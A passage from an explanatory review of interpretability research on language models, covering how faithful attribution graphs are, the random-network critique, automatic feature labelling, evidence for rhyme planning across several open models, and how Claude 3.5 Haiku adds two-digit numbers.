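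Researchers also have some freedom in how they set up an intervention. For each supernode, Ameisen and colleagues try several ranges of layers and use the one with the largest effect, and they also choose the strength. When the 18-layer research model completes the acronym "DAG", reversing the sign of a single feature for "say a word with A in second place" hardly changed the answer's probability, but pushing it to minus five times its normal activation did. They usually alter a whole supernode at once and check only whether the activity of other groups rises or falls. They call this validation "very coarse" because a graph in principle predicts the effect of any one feature on any other at every layer.

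### How well graphs predict interventions

A transcoder could reproduce every MLP output on its training text exactly and still compute those outputs differently from the model. The difference might appear only on unusual text or when someone disturbs the computation. Ameisen and colleagues therefore measured faithfulness in several ways.

The 50% next-token match reported earlier comes from a severe test of the full replacement model, since one error anywhere can make the final answer wrong. A more important test for case studies is whether the graph predicts what happens when researchers intervene.

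The team removed each feature in turn on 20 prompts and compared the effects with the graph's influence scores, which count both direct and indirect paths. The scores predicted changes in the model's output better than direct edges or a feature's activation strength did. For pairs of features, the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.72, where 1 would mean identical order. This is fairly good, but the comparison ignored signs, so it does not test whether one feature excites or inhibits another. The team also used constrained patching and extended the held range two layers past the one the altered feature reads from, so some of the agreement is probably automatic.

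In a more demanding test, the researchers applied the same perturbation to the local replacement model and the original model, then compared the resulting changes at each later layer. One layer on, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies compounded from layer to layer. The directions of the changes diverged gradually, but their sizes became badly mismatched, and more so with larger transcoders. The researchers suspect that the sizes diverge because the local model lacks the usual rescaling of the residual stream.

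These comparisons of disturbances come from the 18-layer model, whose largest transcoder has a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The error for Claude 3.5 Haiku is nearly twice that, so there is little reason to assume its graphs are more faithful than the 18-layer model's.

Ameisen and colleagues note that this decay seems at odds with the success of the interventions in their case studies. The two results are compatible if a graph gets the broad route right but the details wrong, because a case study mostly tests whether a few groups of features go up or down. The main stages of a graph are probably more reliable than the number of steps between them. In the Copenhagen analogy, for example, the cross-layer graph leaves out a chain of features that the original model may use.

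### A check against a known mechanism

Researchers can also test the method on a behaviour that people already understand. In 2023 Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien partly worked out how GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences such as *The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17*. They found MLP neurons that make years before the starting year less likely and later years more likely.

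In Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features on the same model. The transcoder reached 59% token accuracy. They made a graph for the sentence about 1711 and collected the features with the strongest effects on the ten most likely answers. They then varied the starting year over about 100 prompts and calculated how strongly each feature favoured each possible two-digit answer.

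Many of the influential features favoured larger numbers. One of them was active in ordinary text just before the later dates in a series, including a date in Roman numerals. But on the task, it favoured numbers above about 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would support "62" as an answer after 1790. Another feature contributed only when the starting year was 11. A third, which ranked 14th of 137 in influence, favoured small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. A fourth favoured even answers after odd starting years, and in ordinary text it was most active in the middle of pairs such as "pros and cons".

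The graph led Goodfire to the right kind of mechanism without the laborious experiments of 2023, but its results were less clean. The method may not be the only reason. The 2023 study combined many prompts to select its neurons, while Goodfire selected features from one prompt and then picked by hand which to describe. Goodfire's calculation also treated each feature in isolation. And since the 2023 account is partial, a feature that looks out of place may belong to something missing from that account.

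### Which cases reach publication

The one-quarter success rate that Lindsey and colleagues report is a rough estimate, and they themselves judged what counted as satisfying insight. The rate is mainly evidence that the published case studies favour behaviours whose graphs people can read.

Some of the failures have identifiable causes. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software, using scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. They could not trace the refusal back to the request because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. On many prompts, they also found that the important step happened in the attention patterns, which made their graphs "essentially useless".

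The selection of cases is less of a problem for the evidence within each case. Lindsey and colleagues say they tried to choose which cases to study before running their validation experiments. If they kept to this, they did not pick cases because the interventions had worked. The greater risk is that readers will assume the published cases are typical and conclude that models mostly compute in a few easily understood steps. The group says that even its successful case studies cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

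The medical examples in "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" show how much success can vary on similar prompts. In each, Claude 3.5 Haiku reads a description of a patient and names the one thing to ask about next. In the clearest case, the patient is 30 weeks pregnant and has pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. The model's most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication involving high blood pressure.

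The word "preeclampsia" does not appear in the prompt, but the graph contains features for it. Features for pregnancy activate them most strongly, followed by features for blood pressure. The preeclampsia features then activate features for further signs of the condition, including the model's two most likely answers. The graph also contains features for an alternative diagnosis, a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts. When the researchers inhibited the preeclampsia features, the model's most likely answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of the alternative diagnosis. This is good evidence that the model makes a diagnosis before choosing its answer, because the new answer fits the alternative already in the graph.

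A second patient is a 45-year-old man with fatigue, worsening shortness of breath and swollen ankles. The model proposes asking about chest pain. The graph contains features for heart failure, which receive input from the swelling and breathlessness, and features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction of blood flow to the heart. The question is sensible because chest pain is more typical of acute coronary syndrome than of heart failure. But the features for acute coronary syndrome receive only weak input from any of the man's symptoms, and Lindsey and colleagues cannot tell whether the model weighs how likely chest pain is under each diagnosis, nor whether it favours the question because acute coronary syndrome is immediately life-threatening. The graph is also consistent with the model simply associating heart problems with chest pain.

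The model's rationale mentions the danger, but the model wrote it after answering, so it does not establish how the model chose the answer. The group reports an intervention only for the preeclampsia case, which it calls a simple textbook example.

### Explanations of random networks

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in its brain whose signals appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on neural networks produces similar false findings.

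A method that searches a network for traces of a concept can find them even when the network has no use for the concept. Researchers demonstrated this with BERT, an older language model, by setting its weights at random so that it had learned nothing. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and recorded its internal activity. Several of the main patterns in that activity correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activity could predict this better than chance. The activity still carried this information because a random network scrambles its input but does not erase it.

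Méloux and colleagues also cite Heap and colleagues, who found that sparse autoencoders yield seemingly interpretable features in transformers with random weights. Transcoders are a related technique, so a feature with a plausible label is weak evidence that the trained model uses the concept.

The deeper problem, in their view, is that the evidence often fails to single out one explanation. Statisticians call an explanation identifiable when different explanations always predict different observations:

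$$\theta \neq \theta' \;\Longrightarrow\; P_{\theta} \neq P_{\theta'}$$

Here $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are two possible explanations, and $P_{\theta}$ is the probability distribution of the observations if $\theta$ is true. To apply the idea to neural networks, Méloux and colleagues score an explanation $e$ by its average error on a chosen set of questions:

$$L_{\mu}(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[\, D\big(q(\mathcal{C}),\, S_e(q)\big) \right]$$

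$\mathcal{C}$ is the network together with the inputs of interest. A question $q$ might be "What does the model answer if someone suppresses the Texas features?" The true result is $q(\mathcal{C})$, the explanation's prediction is $S_e(q)$, and $D$ measures how far apart they are. The distribution $\mu$ sets the weight of each question. The task is identifiable only if a single explanation has the lowest score.

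Suppose a model has two routes to "Austin", one through Texas and one memorised shortcut, and either is enough on its own. A circuit with only the first route and a circuit with only the second describe different computations, but both score perfectly if the test is only whether a circuit can produce "Austin". Testing what happens when California features replace the Texas features could distinguish them.

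Attribution graphs partly avoid this trap because they show both routes, not just the smallest circuit that suffices. But researchers can get different graphs for the same answer by changing the type of transcoder, the pruning threshold or the grouping of features. Even a single graph can fit several accounts of the model's reasoning, as in the chest-pain case.

Méloux and colleagues propose controls from statistics and from the reforms psychologists adopted after many of their findings failed to replicate. The Claude 3.5 Haiku case studies partly implement some of these controls.

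| Proposed control | Practice in the case studies |
|---|---|
| Apply the method to the same network with random weights | Absent. The main baselines are separate transcoders for each layer and the model's own neurons. |
| Test the finding against a meaningful rival account | Met in some cases. The Dallas study compares two-step reasoning with a memorised shortcut and finds both. |
| Report uncertainty about the explanation | Largely absent. The authors list limitations but give no range of alternative graphs. |
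| Register the analysis in advance | Absent, although the authors fixed labels and groups before they measured the effects of interventions. |
| Share the recorded data | Met in part. Readers can explore the graphs online but cannot run the model themselves. |

The lack of a random-network comparison matters most for the labels. It matters less for the California swap, because a network with random weights would not answer "Austin", and nobody could reliably steer it to "Sacramento". Méloux and colleagues call the random-network test a very low bar. When they applied it to classifiers like the one in the BERT example, it removed some false findings and made the remaining effects much smaller.

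### How far the microscope argument answers the critique

Lindsey and colleagues published nine months before this critique, but they anticipated part of it when they compared their method to a microscope. They expect that thinking of the right hypothesis will often be the hardest step, especially as models become more capable. A researcher who already has a hypothesis can test it with simpler tools. On this view, researchers use graphs mainly to discover hypotheses, so it makes little sense to demand that they register them before looking at a graph.

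This is a reasonable defence of exploring without a plan, but it gives weaker support to any particular finding. The result about the salmon was false even though brain scanners are generally useful. Once a graph has suggested a mechanism, researchers can write down a prediction for new prompts and test it with suitable controls. The preeclampsia experiment partly does this, but on a single prompt.

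Méloux and colleagues are closer to the case-study researchers than the dispute suggests. They do not think a network has one correct explanation. They value explanations that help people predict and control a system, and interventions that change an answer in the expected way are evidence of control. They differ mainly in asking researchers to say beforehand which questions an explanation should answer, and to report how many other explanations would answer them equally well.

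### Automatic labels and a stricter control

People make mistakes when they label features from examples of text. Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled many features involved in addition. They could correct the labels because they could plot each feature's response to every sum of two numbers below 100, but most concepts cannot be checked this completely.

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) replaces the hand labelling with fixed rules. For each graph, a language model writes a few extra prompts that resemble the original but vary its content. Birardi and Paulo record where each feature is most active on these prompts and assign it one of four roles: a detector for a specific word, a detector for a broader concept, a sign of a relationship, or a "say" feature. Features with the same role and name form a supernode. For example, the rules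 label one feature in the Dallas graph "say capital" because, on the extra prompts, it is active on "is", "the" or "as", shortly before the word "capital". On the Dallas prompt it is active on "is", which alone might suggest that it detects that word.

They tested the groups on Gemma 2 2B by swapping features between prompts, as in the California experiment. They started from prompts about each of the 49 other states and tried to make the model answer "Austin". The automatic groups succeeded for 40 states, and groups based on a human annotation of the Dallas graph succeeded for 38. Random sets with the same number of features in each layer never succeeded. A set of about 100 features chosen by their influence in the graph, regardless of meaning, succeeded for six.

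The random sets of features are a more useful control for a case study than a random network, because they test whether the labelled features matter more than others in the same trained model. Birardi and Paulo also let attention change during the interventions, so agreement is less automatic than under constrained patching.

The rules were developed on state capitals and then applied unchanged to three other kinds of question. In the table, a swap counts as a success if the model's continuation contains the first token of the intended answer.

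| Question | Pairs tested | Success with labelled groups | Success with random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a given character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a work's painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The labelled groups did better than the random sets on every kind of question, but the scoring method raised the success rates. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of features and counted the best one. If a swap failed at the usual strength, they searched for a strength that worked. The comparison is fair because they treated the random sets the same way, but the percentages do not measure how the model behaves without intervention. One of the seven combinations changes only the features for the answer itself. If that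 swap succeeds, it shows that the features can produce "Austin", but not whether the model normally reaches it by way of Texas.

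## Planning: choosing a rhyme before writing the line

To complete a rhyming couplet, a language model has to write a second line that makes sense and rhymes with the first. Because it writes one token at a time, it could improvise, looking for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word, or it could plan, choosing the last word first and then writing a line that leads up to it. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned, at least on some poems, though they had expected it to improvise. At least five later papers have looked for the same mechanism in models with public weights. Their conclusions range from planning in every model to planning in hardly any, though much of the variation comes from differing definitions of planning.

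### The couplet about the carrot

The prompt is a request for a rhyming couplet and includes the first line, *He saw a carrot and had to grab it*. Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with *His hunger was like a starving rabbit*. When Lindsey and colleagues made an attribution graph for the word "rabbit", they found an important group of features at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

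In the graph, features on the word "it" activate features for the sound a rhyme needs. The sound features activate features for candidate words, including "rabbit" and "habit". The candidate features then feed into "say rabbit" features at the end of the second line. The line break therefore looks like a planning site, a token position where the model stores a choice about a later word and from which that choice affects what it writes.

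The researchers tested this by suppressing the features for planned words and rhyme sounds and injecting others, which strongly changed the probability of the last word. In one experiment, they suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature from another poem. They tried this at one token position after another, and it changed the ending only at the line break. This is fairly strong evidence of planning, because if the intervention simply made "green" more likely, we would expect it to work at other positions too.

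To test whether the last word Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned also affected the rest of the line, the researchers made a second graph, for the word "like" partway through it. The "rabbit" features were active there too, and they promoted comparison features that are usually active before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model changed its wording to suit the other candidate, "habit", as in *His hunger was a powerful habit*.

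The researchers also had the model rewrite whole lines. After *The silver moon casts its gentle light*, it normally wrote *Illuminating the peaceful night*. With "green" injected, it wrote *Upon the meadow's verdant green*, and with "rabbit" injected, *Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit*. Both lines lead sensibly to the injected word, although neither word rhymes with "light".

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may have improvised, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word. When they injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases.

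"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" gives no margin of error for the 70% injection success rate. If the rate stands for 35 successes in 50 trials, Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 56% to 81%. This interval is not from the paper, and it assumes the trials are independent, but two trials on the same poem are not. If both trials on a poem always had the same outcome, there would in effect be only 25 observations, and the interval would widen to about 50% to 84%. The scoring may also have been generous, since one of the lines printed as a success ends in "hare". The injection rate measures how easily researchers can impose a plan on the model, so it doesn't estimate how often the model plans on its own.

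### Reading a rhyme and using it

A cheaper way to look for plans is to train a probe, a small classifier that guesses something about the text from a model's internal activity. To find out whether the line break carries information about the coming rhyme, researchers record the residual stream $\mathbf{h}$ there for many couplets. They then fit a matrix $W$ and a vector $\mathbf{b}$ so that

$$\mathbf{p} = \text{softmax}(W\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b})$$

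gives a high probability to the rhyming word that the model later writes. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities. If the probe also does well on couplets it was not fitted to, the rhyme is decodable at that position.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that decodability is too weak a standard for planning. A model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on has very predictable later tokens, and a probe could find them early, but the task requires no plan. Probes can also pick up information that the model never uses. For these reasons they set two causal conditions:

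1. *Forward planning.* The model has an internal representation of a later word or concept, and this representation causes the model to write it.
2. *Backward planning.* The same representation causes the model to write words beforehand that prepare for it.

Their example is the sentence *The capital of Texas is Austin*. A model may already represent Austin at the word "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. The representation would then meet only the first condition. It would meet the second if it also led the model to write "is", but that is unlikely because anyone can predict "is" without knowing the capital.

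To test for causes, researchers can use activation patching, which copies activity from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Suppose prompt A calls for one rhyme and prompt B for another. They run the model on A, replace $\mathbf{h}$ at one position with the value $\mathbf{h}^{B}$ from the run on B, and compare

$$P\big(\text{rhyme } B \,\big|\, \mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h}^{B}\big) \quad \text{with} \quad P(\text{rhyme } B).$$

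If the first probability is much higher, later steps of the model draw on what that position holds.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used both techniques on 14 models from Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma-3 and Meta's Llama-3 families. For the probes, they took the first lines of 1,200 couplets written by another language model and recorded each test model's activity as it wrote its own second lines. On ordinary text, a probe predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. Probes at the line break in couplets did far better at predicting the rhyme, which came about eight tokens later on average.

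They also compared the line break with the first token of the second line. In Gemma-3, the probe's advantage at the line break grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest, with 27 billion parameters (27B). In Qwen3 and Llama-3, the advantage was clearly above zero only in the largest models. These results suggest, but do not by themselves show, that large models in all three families plan their rhymes at the line break.

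Ma and Rui point out a more mundane explanation. If attention heads at the line break happen to attend to the previous word, they will copy information about its sound to that position, and a probe will detect it whether or not later computation uses it.

### Where the rhyme takes effect

For the patching experiment, Ma and Rui wrote five pairs of prompts whose first lines end in words of similar meaning but different sound. One line is *She felt a sudden sense of fright*, and its partner ends in "fear" instead. They ran a model on the "fright" version, patched in activity from the "fear" version at one position and one layer, and sampled the second line 20 times for each pair. After one successful patch, the model wrote *and hoped that someone would appear*, which rhymes with "fear" even though that word was not in its prompt.

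In Gemma-3-27B's early layers, patching the last word of the first line changed the rhyme, but the effect dropped sharply around layer 30 of 62. Patching the line break began to change the rhyme at about the same depth. This second effect peaked at layer 33, where 63% of the second lines took the other rhyme (95% interval: 48% to 78%). The interval is wide because the rates for the five pairs ranged from 40% to 90%.

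None of the other 13 models showed this change. Even when Ma and Rui replaced the line break's activity in every layer at once, the other rhyme appeared at most 7% of the time, compared with 67% in Gemma-3-27B. The replacement had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, among others, even though the probes had found the rhyme at the line break in both. In these two models, then, the rhyme information at the line break has little or no detectable effect on the ending.

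The researchers traced the transfer in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30, three of which attend almost exclusively from the line break to the last word. Patching one, two or three of the heads had almost no effect. Patching all five changed the rhyme in 46% of samples. A stricter version that patched only the path from the last word through these heads to the line break changed it in 57%, about 90% of the effect of replacing everything at the line break in the best layer. Random sets of heads had no effect. Which heads matter may still depend on the choice of rhymes, since the evidence comes from the same five pairs.

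Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a similar conclusion about the line break by steering. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, counting ordinary versions and versions with extra training to follow instructions separately. They collected first lines for ten families of rhymes, such as words ending in "-ight", and calculated the average difference between the model's activity on two families:

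$$\mathbf{v}_{A \to B} = 1.5\left(\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{B} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{A}\right)$$

$\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{A}$ is the average residual stream at one position and layer over lines that end in rhyme family A, and $\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{B}$ is the same average for family B. Adding $\mathbf{v}_{A \to B}$ at that single position pushes the model from family A towards family B.

Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all 23 models. In most of them, the target rhyme appeared about as often as correct rhymes do without steering. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. In Gemma 2 9B, the researchers also found a feature for words that rhyme with "night". It was active at the line break after the first line of a couplet but not after the second, when no rhyme is left to find. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B did not respond to line breaks.

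Even Gemma 3 27B does not depend entirely on the line break. Maar and colleagues stopped all later tokens from attending to the last word, to the line break, or to both. The model rhymed poorly when both were blocked but still did well when only one was, though its lines prepared for the rhyme best when both were available. The model probably can get the rhyme from either one and relies mainly on the line break when neither is blocked.

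The only claim to have found the same kind of planning site in very small models has not held up. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, suppressed and injected rhyme features from cross-layer transcoders in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Gemma 2 2B rhymed reliably only after seeing an example of a rhyming couplet, so the prompts had four lines, with the last word left off. For one poem that called for a rhyme with "about", Jacopin injected "around" at each of 31 positions. The probability of "around" stayed at roughly 5 in 100 million at every position but the last, where it rose to 46%. The final position had the largest effect in 70% of the 136 combinations of prompt and rhyme in Gemma 2 2B.

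The first version of the paper called this final position the planning site. In the corrected version of July 2026, Jacopin withdraws the claim that it is the same site as in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Later experiments, which he intends to report separately, found that the same intervention has no effect at the line break in these models, even when the model writes the whole line. The paper still gives evidence that a feature for a word can make the model write that word next. This is expected, as with the "say Austin" features, and is only weak evidence of planning across a line.

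### Whether the rhyme changes the rest of the line

Maar and colleagues distinguish between forward and backward planning in nearly the same way as Hanna and Ameisen, but they test backward planning differently. They take a second line that a model has written, delete its last word and the whole first line, and let the model complete what is left. Nothing in the prompt then indicates that the text should rhyme. If the model still tends to choose a word from the original rhyme family, the earlier words of the second line must make that choice more likely.

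In every model this happened more often than chance. It also happened with steered lines, which led to the new rhyme about as often as normal lines led to the original. For example, Gemma 2 9B completed *The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick* with a line in which the house endures "every trick". After the researchers steered it towards "-ain", it favoured "sun and rain" at the same point. In the four couplets they examined closely, two attention heads accounted for 59% to 93% of such changes in wording.

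Hanna and Ameisen had much less success finding backward planning in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Using attribution graphs made with transcoders, they found a rhyming mechanism that doesn't need it. The larger models begin the second line with little sign of a plan. Towards the end of the line, features for "near the end of a line of poetry" activate and direct attention back to the end of the first line, from which attention heads retrieve the rhyme sound.

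The researchers then tested this by suppressing the rhyme features at the end of the first line and boosting those for another sound. The largest model normally rhymes 60% of the time. After the change, the two largest models switched to the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, which meets the condition for forward planning.

To test for backward planning, they compared the line a model wrote normally with the one it wrote under steering. They removed the last word from each line and had the model complete both, still under steering. If the model had written the steered line to lead up to the new rhyme, it should have reached that rhyme more often from the steered line than from the normal one, but the rates were about equal. With steering off, the models returned to the original rhyme about 60% of the time, even after a steered line.

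This comparison could miss a modest amount of preparation if the first line and the steering are enough to produce the new rhyme whatever the second line contains. The deletion test of Maar and colleagues avoids that problem but could overstate preparation. First lines that end in "night" or "light" probably tend to be about darkness and light, so the average difference between two families of lines may reflect subject matter as well as sound. A line about the moon can lead to "night" even if the model has not planned a rhyme. Ma and Rui reduce this risk by using near-synonyms in their prompt pairs, but they scored only the final rhyme.

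### A chosen word or only a sound

Lindsey and colleagues found features for particular words in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A model could instead plan only the sound "-it" and choose between "rabbit" and "habit" at the end of the line. Steering a model towards a family of rhymes cannot show whether it plans a particular word or only a sound.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) defines planning in terms of a particular word. The method looks for a sparse-autoencoder feature that directly promotes some later token. The model counts as planning only if suppressing this feature early changes the next token and at least one token in between, and removes the planned token from the output. If a feature matters only just before the model writes the word, the paper calls this improvisation.

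The instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B completed the carrot prompt with *A tasty treat, a crunchy habit*. No feature earlier in the line met the researchers' standard for planning. The features behind "habit" fell into two groups, one for sounds such as "et" and one for compulsion, as in "had to grab". Features that promoted "habit" made a difference only at the last step, where the model apparently combined a sound with a theme to produce an ending that rhymes and makes sense. The researchers examined only a part of the model's activity that accounts for at least 60% of its prediction, so they could have missed a weaker plan, but the contrast with Claude 3.5 Haiku on the same first line is clear.

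Maar and colleagues found some evidence that planning for particular words emerges in larger models. They intervened at a couplet's line break to try to steer it towards "night" or "light", which rhyme. The largest change they could produce in either word's probability was 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B. They report this result for a single prompt and suggest the method might work better in models like Claude Haiku.

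Hanna and Ameisen found a rudimentary form of this planning in Qwen3-14B. In a small minority of couplets, a feature such as "say night" was active a few words before the model wrote the word, for instance before "in the night". When they boosted such features in models continuing children's stories, the models often wrote the corresponding word, and larger models more often built a suitable phrase around it. Few outputs met all of their criteria, and the effect depended on how strongly they boosted the features.

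### Planning over a word or two

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* bases the claim in its title mainly on a simpler task than poetry. A model reads *Someone who handles financial records is* and has to continue with "an accountant". It can choose reliably between "a" and "an" only if it has already worked out the noun. Qwen3-14B wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. The two smallest models always wrote "a", and the 4B and 8B models were in between.

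Hanna and Ameisen found features for words such as "accountant" at the position before the article. Deleting them made the models worse at writing "an", and multiplying them by five made the 4B and 8B models much better at it. Neither change had much effect when the correct article was "a", the default. The effects became much weaker when the team froze all other features, so the "accountant" features must act partly through intermediate features for the article, not only by raising "an" directly. This meets both conditions, since the planned noun changes the word before it, but the plan covers only a couple of tokens.

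Maar and colleagues found the same kind of effect in question answering. In all 23 models, steering from an answer such as "an elephant" towards "a whale" shifted the choice between "a" and "an" in the expected direction.

Results for computer code are more mixed. Nainani and colleagues examined 60 short programming tasks that Gemma-2-2B had solved. By their definition, the model planned on 13 and improvised on 11, and they could not classify the other 36. In one task, the model had to sort a list by the second item of each entry. A feature for the "1" that selects this item was active several tokens before the model would write it. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket without specifying how to sort. They found no rule that predicts which tasks involve planning.

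The version of Gemma-2-2B without instruction training solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. It still planned on many of them, sometimes for the wrong token. These results fit Maar and colleagues' finding that instruction-trained models tend to score higher on measures of planning. However, there were few tasks, and Nainani and colleagues picked them because the instruction-trained version had succeeded on them.

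### Which conflicts are real

| Study | Models | Method | Standard for planning | Result for rhymes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Transcoder features, suppressed or injected | A word chosen early that changes the ending and the line | Planning at the line break; planned words in about half of poems; injection worked in 70% of cases |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Sparse-autoencoder features, suppressed | A feature for a later token that also changes the tokens before it | Improvisation on the carrot couplet |
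| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1B to 32B | Steering with average differences | A representation that causes the rhyme and words that make it likelier | Planning in all; line break important only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | Transcoder features, suppressed or boosted | A representation that causes a later word and prepares for it | Forward planning in 8B and 14B; little backward planning |
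| Ma and Rui | 14 models in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, up to 70B | Probes and activation patching | A position where swapped activity changes the rhyme | Line break used only in Gemma-3-27B (peak 63%, interval 48% to 78%) |
| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder features, suppressed and injected | A single position where injection changes the rhyme word | Effect just before the rhyme word; line break inert |

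The widest disagreement, between finding planning in all 23 models and finding it in almost none, is mostly about how to interpret steering at the last word of the first line. Maar and colleagues count it as forward planning when steering there changes the later rhyme. Ma and Rui found the same effect in most of their models but describe those models as simply consulting the rhyme word throughout.

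Their description seems better for changes made in the early layers. At that depth, patching "dark" with activity from "night" is almost the same as changing the word in the prompt. Any model that can rhyme will then produce a different ending, whether it plans or improvises. Steering at the last word therefore shows only that the model uses the word it has to rhyme with, which was already clear. The deletion test is better evidence for planning in the 23 models, because a model that improvises would not need to prepare for the rhyme in the middle of the line.

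Gemma-2-2B may also plan for sounds, even if it improvises the words. Nainani and colleagues count only features that promote a particular later token, so they would not count a feature for "rhymes with -it" even if it influenced the whole line. Their result conflicts with the original case only in that the original model had chosen a word in advance on this couplet and Gemma, as far as they could tell, had not. This is probably a real difference between the two models.

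The two Qwen3 studies largely agree on couplets, though their main findings seem to conflict. Hanna and Ameisen report planning that grows with scale, while Ma and Rui find no use of the line break at any size up to 32B. The planning that grows most clearly is the choice of "an" before "accountant", which Ma and Rui did not test. On couplets, Hanna and Ameisen could change the rhyme by intervening at the end of the first line, which they treat as one place. Ma and Rui separated the line's last word from the line break and found that the rhyme depends on the last word. Patching that word in all layers changed the rhyme in 1% of samples in the smallest Qwen3 model and 76% in the largest, so the effect grows with scale in both studies. A model that retrieves the sound from the first line as it nears the end of the second, as in Hanna and Ameisen's graphs, does not have to store it at the line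 break.

The findings on backward planning in Qwen3 are harder to reconcile. Maar and colleagues report it, but Hanna and Ameisen mostly fail to find it. Besides the differences in their tests described above, the two groups used different interventions. Maar and colleagues' steering vector includes everything that differs on average between two sets of lines. Hanna and Ameisen altered only features that their rules identified as rhyme features, and they say these rules miss a fair number. A weak tendency to prepare for the rhyme would explain both results, and the larger Qwen3 models show some sign of this tendency in Hanna and Ameisen's data. Running both tests on the same lines would settle the question, but neither group reports having done so.

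Jacopin tried six methods that don't rely on transcoder steering, including steering vectors and activation patching, and reports that none ever produced the intended rhyme in Gemma 2 2B. Similar methods have worked elsewhere, which suggests that he applied them in the wrong place. He intervened at the final token of the prompt, whereas Maar and colleagues steered at the end of the first line. Ma and Rui also found no effect when they patched positions after the line break. Jacopin's corrected version limits the claim to the six methods he tried.

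The special role of the line break is the clearest real difference between models. Two groups found it in Gemma 3 27B using different prompts and interventions, and neither found it to any great extent in Qwen3 or Llama. Gemma's tokenizer treats a comma and the line break after it as two tokens, while Qwen3's and Llama's join them into one. This can't be the whole explanation, because the 4B and 12B versions of Gemma 3 split text the same way as the 27B version, yet patching the line break had no effect on them when Ma and Rui tried it. Size alone doesn't explain the difference either, since Gemma 2 9B uses the line break and the larger Llama-3.1-70B does not.

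Of the open models in these studies, Gemma 3 27B most closely matches Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the evidence for it is much more about rhyme sounds than chosen words. The five heads carry the sound of "fear" to the line break. No one yet knows whether the model then selects "appear" there, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to select "rabbit", or waits until the end of the next line.

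## Arithmetic: adding two numbers by parallel routes

Claude 3.5 Haiku can answer *36+59=* correctly without writing out any steps. Ameisen et al. and Lindsey et al. traced how it does this and found that it estimates the size of the sum and separately works out the last digit, rather than using the method children learn at school. Researchers had already proposed two other accounts of addition in models with public weights, one based on a collection of simple rules and the other on rotation, so this account can be compared with them.

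### The sum of 36 and 59

In the attribution graph, the route for size starts with features for numbers close in size to the two being added. These activate a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which activates a feature for "the sum is near 92". The route for the last digit starts with features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9. These activate a feature for that combination, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The researchers call the features that combine the two inputs lookup-table features, because each stores something like one entry in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues also describe a third route of intermediate precision, which helps narrow the estimate.

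An estimate and a last digit are enough because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If the sum ends in 5 and lies between 88 and 97, it must be 95. The estimate can be off by as much as 4, since 95 is the nearest number ending in 5 for every whole number from 91 to 99. An estimate of 89 would be too low because 85 is nearer. The model doesn't need a separate step to carry the one because it estimates from the approximate size of both full numbers, not just their tens digits.

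The lookup-table stage is there for a mathematical reason. Before the threshold applies, a feature's activity is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers. If $f(a,b)$ is this activity for the problem $a+b$, then

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

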